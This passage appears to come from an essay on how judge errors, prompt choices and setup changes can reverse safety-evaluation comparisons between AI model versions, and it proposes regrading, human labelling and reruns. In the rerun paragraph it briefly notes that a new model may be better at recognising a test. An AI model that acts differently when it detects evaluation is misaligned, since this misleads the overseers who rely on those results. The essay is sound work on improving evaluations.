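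| Judge instead of true answers (Fiedler) | Biology accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | 4.8 | -12.7 | 17.5 |
| Question format and grading (Gringras) | Sycophancy score, GPT-5.2 minus Opus 4.6 | 15 | -15 | 30 |

Any of these shifts would reverse category A's 7-point difference. But each comes from a pair of models with different designs or developers, and cases like these attract attention because they are extreme. Successive versions of one model probably write more alike, so a judge should treat them more equally. An error with the 2.4-point standard deviation from Zhang's pair would reverse a real 1-point difference about a third of the time, a 4-point difference about 5% of the time, and a 7-point difference almost never. Small differences are therefore most at risk of being reversed, however many prompts the developer uses.

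### Measuring the errors

Regrading is the easiest check because it needs no new responses. A second judge grades both models' stored responses, and the analyst calculates the gap between the two judges' estimates of the difference between the models in each category. The average gap shows how differently the judges treat the new model overall. The spread of the gaps across categories reflects category-specific error, after the analyst subtracts the spread that random disagreement would produce. The amount to subtract is large, because if the judges disagree at random on 5% of the 400 responses in a category, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

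Two judges can agree on most verdicts and still disagree on the ones that create a difference between models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a judge from another company agreed with the main one on 95.2% of 250 verdicts about harm. In category A, the whole difference comes from 14 verdicts out of 400, or 3.5%, so judges who agree on 95% of responses could still disagree on all 14. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for each model and category.

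Two judges can also make the same mistake. In Fiedler's biology test, a second judge put Gemma 11.5 points behind, within about a point of the first judge's wrong estimate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found requests on which safety judges nearly always agreed with each other but not with human labellers.

A few human labels may be enough to expose such mistakes. In category A, people could read the 36 flagged responses without knowing which model wrote each one. On 15 of the prompts, only the new model failed. If the readers judged six of those 15 responses harmless and agreed with the judge on the other 30 flagged responses, the difference between the models would fall from 7 points to 4. They should also read a random sample of unflagged responses to look for harm that the judge missed.

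With more labels, an analyst can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the formula for the harmful share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for estimating accuracy. The analyst should estimate these rates separately for each model. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the correction moved the biology result from -12.7 to -33.0 points, further from the true value of 4.8.

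A developer can remove errors from changes in the setup by rerunning the old model alongside the new one, with the same prompts, judge and settings. Comparing the rerun with the old model's stored results also shows how much those changes mattered. The average difference across categories estimates the error they all share, and any variation between categories beyond sampling noise estimates the category-specific error. A rerun can't reveal whether the judge is biased against the new model's style, or whether the new model is better at recognising a test.

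Replacement prompts test whether a result depends on the original choice of prompts. A different team should write them using only a description of the category, unlike in a retest meant to undo selection. If both sets have 200 prompts, sampling noise alone gives the difference between their results a variance of 8. An extra error of 2 points in each set would double that to 16. A test on a single table of twelve categories would detect the increase only 57% of the time, so developers should combine results from several releases.

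Outsiders could do part of this work with the anonymous list of verdicts used to fit a logistic model, if the developer added each prompt's category and scenario, the second judge's verdicts and any human labels. The developer should also mark prompts that are new since the last release, so that readers can recompute the difference on the unchanged ones. It would need to publish the judge's exact instructions, the system prompts, the agent software, the token limits and the date of each run. Outsiders could regrade the responses only if they had access to them. The developer could share responses that are too dangerous to publish with vetted evaluators. To rerun the old model or try replacement prompts, outsiders would need detailed category descriptions and access to both models with the same safeguards as in the original test.
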